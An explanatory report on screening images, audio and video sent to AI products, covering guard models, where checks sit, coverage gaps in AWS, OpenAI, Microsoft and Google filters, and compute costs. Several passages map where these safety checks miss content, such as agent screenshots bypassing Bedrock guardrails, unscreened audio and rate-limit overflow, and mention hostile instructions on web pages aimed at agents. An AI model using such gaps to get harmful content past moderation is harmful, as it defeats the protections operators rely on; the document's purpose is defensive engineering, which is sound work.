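# Deciding whether to screen images, audio and video sent to AI models: cost, delay and coverage

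## How AI products check what users send them

Users of AI products can attach a photograph, a scanned contract, a voice message or a video and ask the model questions about it. Each kind of input, whether text, images, audio or video, is called a modality.

Companies that run AI products commonly check what users send for harmful content, such as requests for help with weapons or sexual material involving children. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) calls such moderation a standard part of language-model systems. Screening is an automatic check of an input, separate from the judgement of the host model, which is the model that answers the user. Developers also train the host model itself to refuse certain requests. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) classes this training as a model-level safeguard and the separate check as a system-level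 one. When a product uses both, a person seeking harmful help has to get past both.

Companies began by screening text and have extended screening unevenly to images, audio and video. A company may check every typed message, some images and no recordings. This can be a sensible saving or can leave the product poorly protected, depending on what a check costs, how long it takes and what it catches.

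### From upload to answer

Chi and colleagues describe a request that is hard to check, in which a user sends a photograph of several objects and types "how do I buy this". Suppose the photograph measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

The host model reads its input in units called tokens. A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, so the question is a handful of tokens. Software divides a picture into a grid and turns each square into a token. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the size of each square as 28 by 28 pixels. The photograph needs 36 squares in each direction, or 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, for its model GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the number of squares by 1.2, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels counts as 1,229 tokens. By either method, the photograph accounts for more than 99% of the tokens the user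 sent. Software also turns recordings and video into tokens, using short slices of sound and individual frames.

The request then goes through three stages, which *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a picture of a cat and the question "What animal?". In the first stage, encoding, a vision encoder (a neural network attached to the language model) converts the squares into numbers that the language model can process alongside words. In the second, prefill, the language model processes the picture and question together in a single pass and produces the first token of the answer. In the third, decoding, it writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, reusing intermediate results stored during prefill so that it doesn't have to process the picture again for each token.

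The user sees nothing until prefill ends. Engineers measure this wait as the time to first token, which *EAServe* (2026) counts from the arrival of the request and which includes encoding, prefill and any queueing. Prefill takes more work as the input grows, so a large picture adds to the wait even without screening.

### Where a check can sit

A check can run at four points along this route. The usual tool is a guard model, a separate model that developers train to label an input or an answer as safe or unsafe.

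The earliest point at which a product can check a user's input is before the host model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers who build AI agents, explains that checking there can save money because a small model can stop a malicious request before an expensive one runs. Some early checks need no guard model. On products it runs itself, Anthropic computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). This comparison finds only material that someone has already catalogued, so detecting new material requires a check that can classify what an image shows.

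A check can also run at the same time as the host model. OpenAI's developer kit does this by default because it shortens the wait, though the host model may already have used tokens or operated a tool by the time the check flags a problem. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside the conversation, each for a particular type of harm. A similar method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the host model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses probes to reduce the computing needed for screening. Because the host model has already processed an image, the probe doesn't have to process it again.

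The third point at which a company can check is the model's answer. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which describes a guard model made by Meta, compares this with checking the input. An input check catches unsafe content before the host model responds. An output check gives the host model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe request, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking inputs reduced violations more than checking outputs did, but also led to more refusals. The answer is usually text even when the user sends a photograph, so a text-only guard can still check it.

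The last method, offline monitoring, checks saved traffic after the user has received the answer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, explains that offline monitors perform better than real-time ones because they are not subject to the same limits on computing and delay. However, they cannot intervene immediately. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often harmful exchanges get past the real-time monitors and how often those monitors flag legitimate content. Stored traffic can also reveal patterns that no single message contains. To find them, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of trouble.

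Products that search documents or operate other software can run checks at more points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists retrieved documents and tool calls among them, but describes checks on inputs and outputs as the most common. Images can also enter by these other routes, for instance when an agent takes a screenshot halfway through a task.

### What a guard model takes in and gives out

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is a convenient example because Meta has published the exact prompt it takes. It has 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and accepts text and images. Meta made it by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, and training the rest to classify content. About three-quarters of the training examples contained only text.

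Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for checking a conversation. The prompt first states whether to check the user's messages or the AI system's. It then lists fourteen unsafe categories, coded from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of tools that run code. A company can rewrite the category descriptions to fit its own policy. The conversation comes next, with image tokens where the user attached the picture, followed by an instruction on how to reply.

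The guard outputs the single word "safe" for harmless content. Otherwise, it outputs "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of the violated categories on the second. In a sample run that NVIDIA reproduces, a typed question about making a bomb yields "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. The guard writes only a few tokens, while the host model may write several pages, so most of the guard's work is processing the input.

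Llama Guard 4 checks the photograph of objects from its pixels, which it receives as tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, plus a shrunken copy of the whole picture for an overall view. Meta tells developers to give the guard images in the same resolution and aspect ratio as the host model gets. It also warns that the guard classifies text and images together and is not meant for classifying images alone. When the guard checks the user's message, the prompt must leave out the host model's answer. When it checks the answer, the prompt also includes the user's message as context.

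Guard models have since become smaller, but they don't always accept more types of input. In 2026, Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA built a Nemotron moderator with 4 billion parameters that labels the prompt, image and answer together. It accepts only one image, so it can't check video, audio or multi-page documents.

### Measuring what a guard catches and what it gets wrong

Two rates describe a guard's performance. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. This table uses invented counts for a guard that checks 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are harmful.

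| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful photographs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless photographs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The guard catches 60 of the 100 harmful photographs, a recall of 60%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 60 of its 555 flags are right, about one in nine. Harmless inputs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false-positive rate can leave a company blocking mostly innocent users. Flagging on weaker evidence would catch some of the 40 missed photographs but also raise more false alarms.

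Both rates also apply to checks on answers, and Llama Guard 4's published figures come from such checks. According to NVIDIA, the guard caught 69% of unsafe answers for English text on Meta's in-house test set, with a false-positive rate of 11%. Recall fell to 41% for conversations with one image and was 61% for those with several. The false-positive rate was 9% in both cases.

These percentages depend heavily on the examples in the test. Chi and colleagues measured 92% recall on answers for Llama Guard 3 Vision, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4. On the later test set, its recall with single images was about 31%, compared with 41% for Llama Guard 4. The two tests used different examples and may have averaged the results differently, so recall on one test is not a reliable guide to recall on another, and even less so to recall on a product's real traffic.

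Accuracy also depends on whether the check runs on the user's prompt or the model's answer. In their own test, Chi and colleagues found a recall of 62% on prompts and 92% on answers, with false-positive rates of 5.2% and 1.6% respectively. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity of prompts that combine a picture with text. If a photograph shows an illegal weapon among kitchenware, the safety of "how do I buy this" depends on which object the user means, which the model's answer often makes clear.

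### Why a text guard cannot read a picture or a sound

A text guard has no encoder for images or audio. Given the same request, it receives five harmless words and nothing about the objects. For the guard to check the photograph, other software must first convert it to text. Character recognition can extract any writing, and a captioning model can describe the scene. Speech recognition can transcribe a recording. Each conversion takes additional computing and time, and the guard can act only on what the conversion put into words.

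How much information is lost when an input is converted to text depends on the input. Character recognition may capture nearly everything in a clean scan of a typed letter, but it gets nothing from a photograph without writing. Speech falls in between. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists harms that a transcript often fails to preserve, including a scream of distress, the sound of someone handling a weapon and the cloned voice of a public figure. The harm can also come from the combination of words and voice. For example, sexual words in a child's voice produce the same transcript as the same words in an adult's voice.

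Kang and colleagues built a guard with two paths. One examines the sound itself for unsafe noises and for features of the speaker's voice. The other transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a text guard. A final step combines the two results according to the product's rules. For their benchmark, they kept only unsafe clips that standard transcript checks had failed to flag. The benchmark therefore shows that such clips exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

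More tools can now check images, audio and video. Chi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most guard models took only text, and Kang and colleagues repeated the point in 2026, but by then Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had released guard models for text, images, video and audio in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. Text-only guards are still useful, because in tests by Singh and colleagues, the text-only Qwen3Guard did better than their image-capable model on established text benchmarks.

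A company can therefore find some way to check almost anything a user uploads. Running every check on every upload would raise computing costs and delay any answer that has to wait for the results. With limited money and time, a company has to decide which non-text inputs to check, how thoroughly, and when.

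## What coverage means, and what current screening products cover

A company can truthfully say that it screens images even if it checks them only for nudity, or only in one of its apps. A fuller description would state the check's coverage, which has five dimensions:

- the modality, such as text, images, audio or video
- the harm category, such as violence or instructions for crime
- the product or region, including the route by which an input reaches the host model
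- the share of matching traffic that the check examines
- whether the result arrives in time to block the input or the answer

The first three dimensions define the cells of a grid. One cell might be violent images that users upload to a company's chat app in Europe. The other two dimensions describe what happens in each cell. For example, the company might check 80% of those images and be able to block them before the host model answers. A company can truthfully say "we screen images" even if it has a check in only one image cell.

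Coverage limits how much harm a filter can catch, however good its recall. Suppose users send a company 1,000 harmful images, of which 700 arrive through products with an image filter. Of those 700, 350 belong to categories that the filter looks for, and 280 of those 350 fall within its size and rate limits. If the filter's recall is 60%, it flags 168 images, or about 17% of the 1,000. These numbers are invented, but product documents describe limits of each kind.

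### Amazon's image filter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' AI models through Bedrock. Customers can add Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for prompts and answers. The content filters handled only text until December 2024, when AWS began a trial of image checks in 11 regions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports multimodal toxicity detection for image content (Preview)* (2024).

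The preview checked images for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. According to AWS's longer launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports multimodal toxicity detection with image support (preview)*, two other categories, misconduct and prompt attacks, still applied only to text. Misconduct includes help with crime or fraud. Prompt attacks are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training or its developer's instructions.

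AWS made image filters for all six categories generally available on 28 March 2025, but only in four regions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). Availability still depends on the customer's region, according to AWS's current documentation, *Block harmful images with content filters*.

| Harm category | Images, December 2024 preview | Images now, four regions | Images now, eight preview regions |
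|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, insults, sexual content, violence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misconduct, prompt attacks | No | Yes | No |

Only the Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo regions have all six categories. Seven of the eight preview regions, including London and Ohio, were in the original preview and still have its four categories. The same image filter therefore covers more categories in Frankfurt than in London.

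Customers have to switch on the image filter, because a guardrail checks only text by default. AWS's sample code for setting up the filter applies the original four categories to images and leaves misconduct and prompt attacks as text-only. A developer in Frankfurt who copies those settings gets only the image coverage available in London.

The filter accepts still images in PNG and JPEG format but not images with embedded video. AWS lets customers send documents, audio and video to models through Bedrock, but the separate call that runs a guardrail accepts only text or images, according to AWS. A customer can therefore send a model a recording that the guardrail cannot check as audio.

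AWS advertises that its filters block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. A later AWS post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, gives the same figure as the filters' accuracy. These are different measures, since accuracy also depends on how many harmless images the filters correctly let through. Neither announcement gives a false-positive rate or a breakdown by category, so a customer can't tell how well the filters work in any one cell of the grid.

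### How the other large products compare

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also offer screening to companies that build AI products. OpenAI's free moderation model scores text and images for several kinds of harm, but OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists audio and video as unsupported. A check within Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety examines an image together with its accompanying text. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and answers, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes its limits.

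| | Bedrock Guardrails | omni-moderation | Azure AI Content Safety, image-and-text check | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks images for | Six categories, or four in preview regions | Six of its 13 categories | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Policy violations, sensitive data and embedded threats |
| Audio and video | No | No | No | No |
| Where image checks work | 12 regions, eight of them in preview | No regional limit listed | Certain Azure regions | US and EU multi-regions, in preview |
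| What blocks a flagged image | Bedrock, if the customer attaches the guardrail to the model call | The customer's application | The customer's application | The customer's application |

OpenAI's moderation model has the widest gap between its text and image categories. It checks images for violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three types of self-harm content. It checks only text for harassment, hate, advice on committing crimes and sexual content involving minors. For that last category, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier.

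If an application sends a picture without text, the moderation model returns a score of 0 for every text-only category. A developer could easily mistake this for a clean result, but the model didn't check the picture for those harms. A separate field in the response lists the input types that each score applies to, so developers can tell whether a 0 means the picture was clean or wasn't checked. The lack of image screening for criminal advice matters most in products whose users upload documents and diagrams, which often contain instructions.

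Google added image checks later than its rivals. It launched Model Armor in February 2025 and began previewing image screening on 25 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Coverage also depends on how a company connects to the service. A company that calls Model Armor directly can send text, documents and images. Google also offers six integrations that build the checks into other services, so customers write less code. Five accept only text, and the sixth, for Google's workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, also accepts documents.

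Model Armor can block violations automatically through its integrations, but it accepts images only through the direct connection, which reports violations without blocking them. A customer who wants to stop harmful images therefore has to write the blocking step into their own application.

Microsoft has broader defaults for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure. It filters text, vision, image-generation and audio models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks requests that reach its severity threshold. The filters don't cover Whisper, which transcribes speech. Microsoft defines its severity levels for text and images but not for sound. It also doesn't specify whether the filter for audio models examines the sound or a transcript, so a "yes" for audio in a coverage grid could mean either.

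### Traffic that a check misses or flags too late

Rate and size limits can reduce the share of traffic that a filter examines. AWS limits image checks to 25 per second and doesn't let customers change this. Google Cloud allows 1,200 Model Armor requests per minute by default, though customers can ask for more. Model Armor takes one image at a time and can't take text in the same request, so checking a message with text and three pictures, plus the model's answer, takes five requests. The default quota therefore covers 240 such exchanges a minute.

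When a customer exceeds the quota, Google returns an error, and the customer has to decide how its application will handle the message. Sending it to the host model unscreened reduces coverage when the product is busiest, while refusing it denies service to legitimate users. Google also skips any file or text larger than 4 MB, according to its release notes, so a company has to decide separately whether to accept large files.

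Some checks cover every input without blocking any. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores along with a model's answer, but the model generates the answer regardless of the scores. If the application streams the answer to the user as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. A developer who wants to use the scores for blocking has to hold back the whole answer until then.

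Companies sometimes choose to run a filter without blocking anything. Google Cloud recommends that customers start in an "inspect only" mode, which logs violations but lets the traffic through, so that they can see how often the filter would interrupt users. AWS has a similar mode for testing. This is a sensible way to introduce a filter, but it only monitors traffic until the company turns on blocking.

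### Inputs that don't fit a single row

A list of supported formats can overstate coverage of some common inputs that combine modalities or reach the model by an unusual route.

#### A scanned PDF

Each page of a scanned PDF is an image. Model Armor extracts text from PDFs but doesn't screen images inside files, according to Google Cloud. It therefore checks a contract exported from a word processor, but may not check a scan of the same contract unless the scanning software added a layer of readable text. The grid needs separate rows for exported and scanned documents.

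The software that connects a company to a filter can narrow coverage further. Bifrost, a gateway program that passes requests between a company's applications and outside AI services, can send images to Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor, but not files or PDFs. In both cases, the customer has to turn on image screening.

For typed pages, character recognition followed by a text filter is a better option than converting each page to an image and checking the image. AWS evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, and Microsoft reads at most 1,000 characters. A full typed page usually has several hundred words, so either check would miss much of it.

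#### A screenshot taken by an agent

When an agent uses a tool to capture the screen, the application returns the screenshot to the host model as a tool result. A guardrail attached to a Bedrock conversation doesn't evaluate tool results that the application returns, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. The guardrail can therefore check an image that a user attaches but miss the same image when an agent captures it. The developer can close this gap by sending the screenshot to the guardrail in a separate call.

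Microsoft can check what a tool returns, but only in preview and only for agents that customers build with its agent service. A guardrail that the customer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the agent's model. If the customer sets a violence check for the model but leaves it out of the agent's guardrail, the agent runs without that check.

Screenshots also raise the risk of prompt attacks, because a web page on the screen can contain instructions aimed at the agent. A violence or nudity filter isn't designed to detect these. Bedrock can check images for prompt attacks in its four fully supported regions. Microsoft lists prompt attacks among the default checks for vision models, but it prices Prompt Shields, its service for detecting them, by the amount of text, which suggests that the service analyzes text rather than images.

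#### A voice message

LiteLLM, another gateway, screens live voice conversations by checking transcripts, according to its *Realtime API Guardrails*. When the user stops speaking, OpenAI's software transcribes the recording and LiteLLM applies a filter to the transcript. LiteLLM prevents the host model from replying until the filter finishes. If the filter finds a violation, the user hears a spoken warning.

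The filter can stop an answer before it begins. However, it checks only the transcript, not the sound itself, so a company should enter it in the grid as "speech, transcript only".

Only one of LiteLLM's built-in filters supports this arrangement. If a developer selects another one, LiteLLM logs an error and starts without the filter, leaving voice conversations unprotected even if the developer chose full coverage. Testing a filter with a sample recording before relying on it can reveal this problem.

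#### A picture that is harmless without its caption

A photograph of a bridge and the words "I've picked the place" are each harmless alone, but together they may show that someone is planning suicide. A company that checks every image and every message separately can miss this, even though it covers 100% of both.

Microsoft's image-and-text check examines a picture, any writing in it and the accompanying message together. It entered public preview in September 2024 (Shao, 2024, *Multimodal Public Preview Blog*). The message can be up to 1,000 characters long, and the service examines only the first frame of an animated image. AWS also lists combinations of text and images among the content its filter can moderate.

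Model Armor can't accept a picture and its caption in one request. According to Google Cloud, it also checks each prompt and answer without the conversation history, so it can't connect a photograph in one message with a question in the next. A coverage grid should therefore have a row for text and images combined, as well as rows for text alone and images alone.

### How often companies screen only text

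The engineering effort needed to support a guard model can limit coverage even when a suitable model exists. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a library that gives developers a common way to run different guard models. According to its *Llama Guard* page, it supports the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3 and deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which also accepts images.

Mozilla.ai gives two reasons why the library can't screen images with Llama Guard 4. The model needs additional software to process images, which none of the library's optional packages include. The function that runs the check also accepts only text, so developers couldn't pass it an image even if they installed that software. They can still run Llama Guard 4 without the library, but they have to write and maintain the connecting code themselves.

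AWS describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. It says that text filtering is well established, but that filtering images has required additional tools, often with different categories and thresholds. As a result, a product might block a written description of something harmful but allow a picture of it. AWS was promoting a product to solve this problem, and it gives no figures for how many companies have the problem.

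Default settings make text-only screening more likely. Bedrock Guardrails and Bifrost check images only if the customer turns that on, and none of Google's six integrations can check images. Microsoft screens images by default for vision models, so a company that never changes its settings may have image screening on Azure but not on Bedrock.

This evidence shows that companies can easily end up screening only text, but not that they often do. None of these vendors reports what share of its customers has turned on image checks or cites a survey of companies that use AI models. Chi and colleagues and Kang and colleagues wrote that most guard models took only text, but they were describing the available tools, not what companies had installed. To settle the question, a survey would have to cover both which inputs companies' products accept and which they check, because a product that accepts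 only text has no incoming images to check.

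## The computing cost of checking an image, a recording or a video

A company that checks images, audio or video as well as text has to pay for extra computing. A guard model does most of this computing as it processes the input, and the amount depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens. Developers often publish both figures, so a company can estimate the cost before it builds anything.

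### The arithmetic of one check

To process a token, a guard model multiplies the numbers that represent it by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The cost of reading an input is therefore roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A guard with 12 billion parameters, such as Llama Guard 4, performs about 24 billion operations per token, so it needs about 2.4 trillion operations for a 100-token message and about 38.4 trillion for a 1,600-token input.

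The guard then makes one pass for every token it writes. Like the host model, it reuses stored results, so each pass processes only the newest token. Writing a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as reading one, but much more time, because the guard reads many tokens at once and writes them one by one.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. Attention adds little computation for a single picture but more for a long video, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of tokens. The formula also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. This is true of Llama Guard 4, which Meta built with "dense" layers. Many large host models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those.

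### A daily bill for 10 million checks

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists Llama Guard 4 on its *Meta* page at $0.18 per million tokens for both input and output. At that price, a company that checks 10 million messages a day, each 100 tokens long, would pay $180 a day for input. If each message also had an image of 1,500 tokens, the company would pay $2,880 a day, or 16 times as much.

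That comparison leaves out the policy prompt, the text defining what counts as harmful, which the guard processes at every check. Meta's full descriptions of its fourteen categories run to several hundred words, so 500 tokens is a reasonable allowance. Including it raises the daily bills to $1,080 without an image and $3,780 with one. The image still adds $2,700 a day, but the bill with an image is now only 3.5 times as large.

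The assumed 1,500 tokens is close to the real figure. Google's *Source code for maxtext.multimodal.processor_llama4*, part of a software library that can run Meta's models, contains the rule for turning a picture into Llama 4 tokens. Llama Guard 4 uses the same image encoder. The rule divides a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels into nine tiles and adds the shrunken copy. Each of these ten pieces becomes 144 tokens, and 12 more tokens mark where the pieces begin and end, for a total of 1,452.

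The cost of checking a picture depends heavily on its size. A picture that fits in one tile takes 147 tokens, while one that fills the maximum of 16 tiles takes 2,467. With the text and policy prompt included, the daily bill ranges from about $1,345 to $5,521. A company could save money by shrinking every picture before the check, but the guard might then miss small writing that the host model can read.

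Llama Guard 4 doesn't accept audio or video, so the example now assumes a hypothetical guard of the same size and price that counts tokens as Google's Gemini models do. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* gives fixed rates per second of 32 tokens for audio and 263 for video. At those rates, a minute of audio is 1,920 tokens and a minute of video is 15,780.

| What the user sends with 100 tokens of text | Tokens in the attachment | Tokens per check, with policy prompt | Cost of 10 million checks | Compared with text alone |
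|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 600 | $1,080 | 1.0 |
| A photograph, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 1,452 | 2,052 | $3,694 | 3.4 |
| A minute of audio | 1,920 | 2,520 | $4,536 | 4.2 |
| A minute of video | 15,780 | 16,380 | $29,484 | 27.3 |

A minute of speech takes only slightly more computing to check than one photograph, although a transcript of the same minute might have just 200 tokens. Checking a long document can take more computing than checking a video. Google treats the pages of a PDF as images, according to its *Count tokens for Gemini models*. If each page had as many tokens as the photograph, a 20-page scan would have 29,040 tokens, nearly twice as many as the minute of video.

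These bills assume that every message has an attachment, which is rare in a general-purpose product. If 5% of the 10 million messages included a photograph and 1% included a minute of video, a company that already pays $1,080 a day to check the text would pay another $131 a day for the photographs and $284 for the videos. A company therefore needs to know its mix of traffic to judge whether image screening is expensive.

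### The cost as a share of the host model's work

For many companies, the relevant measure is overhead, the extra computing that screening adds as a share of the host model's own computing. A large attachment increases both amounts, because the host model also has to process it.

A hypothetical host model has 120 billion parameters, all active, and writes 300-token answers. For a 100-token message, it processes 400 tokens, and the 12-billion-parameter guard processes 600, including its policy prompt. Because the guard is a tenth of the host's size, checking the message adds 15% to the host's computation. If the user adds the photograph, the host processes 1,852 tokens and the guard 2,052, and the overhead falls to 11%. The image check costs more than the text check, but it is a smaller part of what the company spends on the request.

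Real overheads can be higher. For example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by about 25%. The overhead depends mostly on the guard's size relative to the host's, so a company with a small, cheap host model has the most to gain from a small guard.

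### Guards that explain themselves

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their developers expect this to improve accuracy, and it also lets human reviewers read the reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning is worth the delay it adds.

Na built ResponseGuard, a guard model with 2 billion parameters that generates no text. It processes the request, the answer and any image in one pass, and a small final layer turns the result into a probability of harm. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that generates about 238 tokens per verdict. Both models learned from the same 123,093 examples, but Na removed the written reasoning from the examples used to train ResponseGuard.

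The comparison uses F1, a score that combines recall and precision and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of a guard's flags that are right. The invented guard described earlier caught 60 of 100 harmful photographs, but only 60 of its 555 flags were right, so its F1 would be about 18 out of 100.

| | ResponseGuard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time per verdict | 67.6 ms | 10.12 s |
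| F1 on answers, all tests | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| F1 on requests, all tests | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| F1 on requests, text tests | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| F1 on requests, HarmImg image test | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| F1 on requests, SPA-VL image test | 82.41 | 86.47 |

ResponseGuard was about 150 times faster than the reasoning guard and slightly more accurate at judging answers. It was less accurate at judging requests, mostly because of the two image tests. Na timed both guards on one RTX A6000 graphics processor, but took the reasoning guard's accuracy from its developers' published results. The guards were also built on different base models, so ResponseGuard's lead of less than one point on answers is too small to show which design is more accurate. Still, the result suggests that a guard doesn't have to write 238 tokens to judge an answer well.

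The 150-fold difference is in waiting time. By the formula above, the reasoning guard does only about twice as much arithmetic for a 600-token input. A busy service can write verdicts for many users at once and make better use of its hardware, so using the reasoning guard would raise its computing bill by much less than 150-fold. Each image adds a fixed 88 ms. If that applies to both guards, ResponseGuard is only about 65 times faster when the user sends a picture.

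Na also looked into why images were harder. When the reasoning guard wrote its reasoning again, its verdict changed for only 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images. When it decided, only about 6% of its attention went to image tokens, compared with the 47% they would have received if attention were spread evenly. Na suspects that the image encoder is the weak point, since neither guard's developers retrained it, but did not test this by retraining one. If Na is right, a company should spend its money on a better encoder, instead of longer reasoning, to improve image checks.

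ResponseGuard's errors on images were mainly false alarms. Its average precision fell from 81.7% on text tests to 67.7% on image tests, while its recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%. Other guards mainly miss harmful images. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, missed almost all the harmful images in HarmImg, where its F1 was 0.48 out of 100. Its F1 on SPA-VL was 54.86. A company can therefore pay for a large image guard and get almost no protection for some kinds of image.

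A fast guard also makes it practical to check an answer sentence by sentence as the host model writes it. In Na's test, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Longer answers take more computing, since a 20-sentence answer needs 20 checks.

#### Labels and explanations from the same guard

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same image guard with and without explanations. The guard, SafeVision, has 8 billion parameters. It took 65 ms per image to give a label and 313 ms, almost five times as long, to give a label with an explanation. Both modes had the same average accuracy, 89.1%, on six public tests that each covered one kind of harmful image.

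The length of the label also affects how long a check takes. Xu and colleagues cut SafeVision's time per check by 18% by changing its vocabulary so that each category name became a single token.

SafeVision's advantage over other models depends on the test. With explanations, it scored 92.0% and 91.3% on two test sets that its developers built, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. On UnsafeBench, which another team built, SafeVision scored 71.4% and GPT-4o scored 70.3%. SafeVision's advantage in speed was much larger, since GPT-4o took about five seconds per image.

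Xu and colleagues also tested small classifiers that look for one type of harm. A violence detector took 33 ms and was 84.3% accurate on a violence test, close to SafeVision's 87.7%. For a single category, the small classifier offers the better trade-off between speed and accuracy. But the violence detector scored zero on the tests for nudity and cigarettes, so a company that wants broad coverage would have to run several such classifiers. Running the best ones in the comparison for sexual content, weapons and violence one after another would take 188 ms, nearly three times as long as SafeVision takes to produce a label.

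#### One guard for every modality

GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard for text, images, video and audio, also writes out its reasoning. During training, Zhu and colleagues penalised long explanations when the verdict was correct, and the average output fell from about 280 tokens to 177 with almost no effect on accuracy. At the speed Na measured for a guard with 3 billion parameters, writing 177 tokens would take about 7.5 seconds.

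The developers released versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their average F1 scores on requests are almost the same, at 86.20 and 86.39, although the larger one needs more than twice as much computation per token. The larger guard is clearly better only on video, with an F1 of 81.18 compared with 77.73. A company that screens no video would gain little by using the larger version.

The 7-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on requests is 82.0 for text, 92.4 for images and 86.0 for audio. It may score lower on other data, because many of the tests come from the same collections as its 181,000 training examples. Its audio results also vary widely. It scored 99.95 on a test of spoken attempts to get around a model's safety training, but 45.43 on MuTox, a test of toxic speech in many languages.

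### Splitting sound from words

AudioGuard avoids running a large model on every recording by using small models in two paths that run at the same time, one for the sound and one for the transcript. Kang and colleagues built the sound path by adding a small classifier to an existing speaker-recognition model. The transcript path passes Whisper's transcript to a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 model.

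AudioGuard's whole check took 1.42 seconds per recording, compared with 3.25 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.54 seconds for GPT-Audio. The latter two are general-purpose models that the researchers instructed to act as guards. Across seven tests, average accuracy was 87.1% for AudioGuard, 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio. A verdict counted as correct only if the guard was right about both the sound and the words.

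The speed comparison favors AudioGuard, which ran on a local graphics processor, while the times for the other two include sending each recording over the internet. The score comparison favors it too, because three of the seven tests come from the researchers' own benchmark, which they built around the kinds of harm AudioGuard looks for. On the four outside tests, AudioGuard averaged 87.6% and Gemini 3 averaged 83.6%, a lead of 4 points instead of 13. The outside tests are the better guide for a company that expects mostly ordinary speech.

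The split design lets a company pay only for the part it needs. A voice-cloning service that wants to block copies of famous voices can run the sound path without transcription. A company that already transcribes its calls could add the sound path without paying for speech recognition twice.

### Reusing the host model's work

All these guards repeat work that the host model does anyway, and a company can save most of it by reusing the host's results.

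Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured several ways of doing this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a study mainly of whether a check has to read picture and text together. A probe saves the most computation. The simplest type multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. This takes thousands of operations per input, compared with trillions for a guard model.

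A company can also run a second safety check with the full model without repeating all the work. It can reuse the image encoder's output, or reuse the stored results of the host's prefill and add a safety question at the end. The table gives the time per request for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one graphics processor.

| Kind of check | What it reuses | One request at a time | 32 requests together |
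|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate safety pass | Nothing | 95.82 ms | 112.31 ms |
| Safety question after the stored image | Results of prefill | 45.27 ms | 9.90 ms |
| Probe | Activations | 0.234 ms | 0.100 ms |

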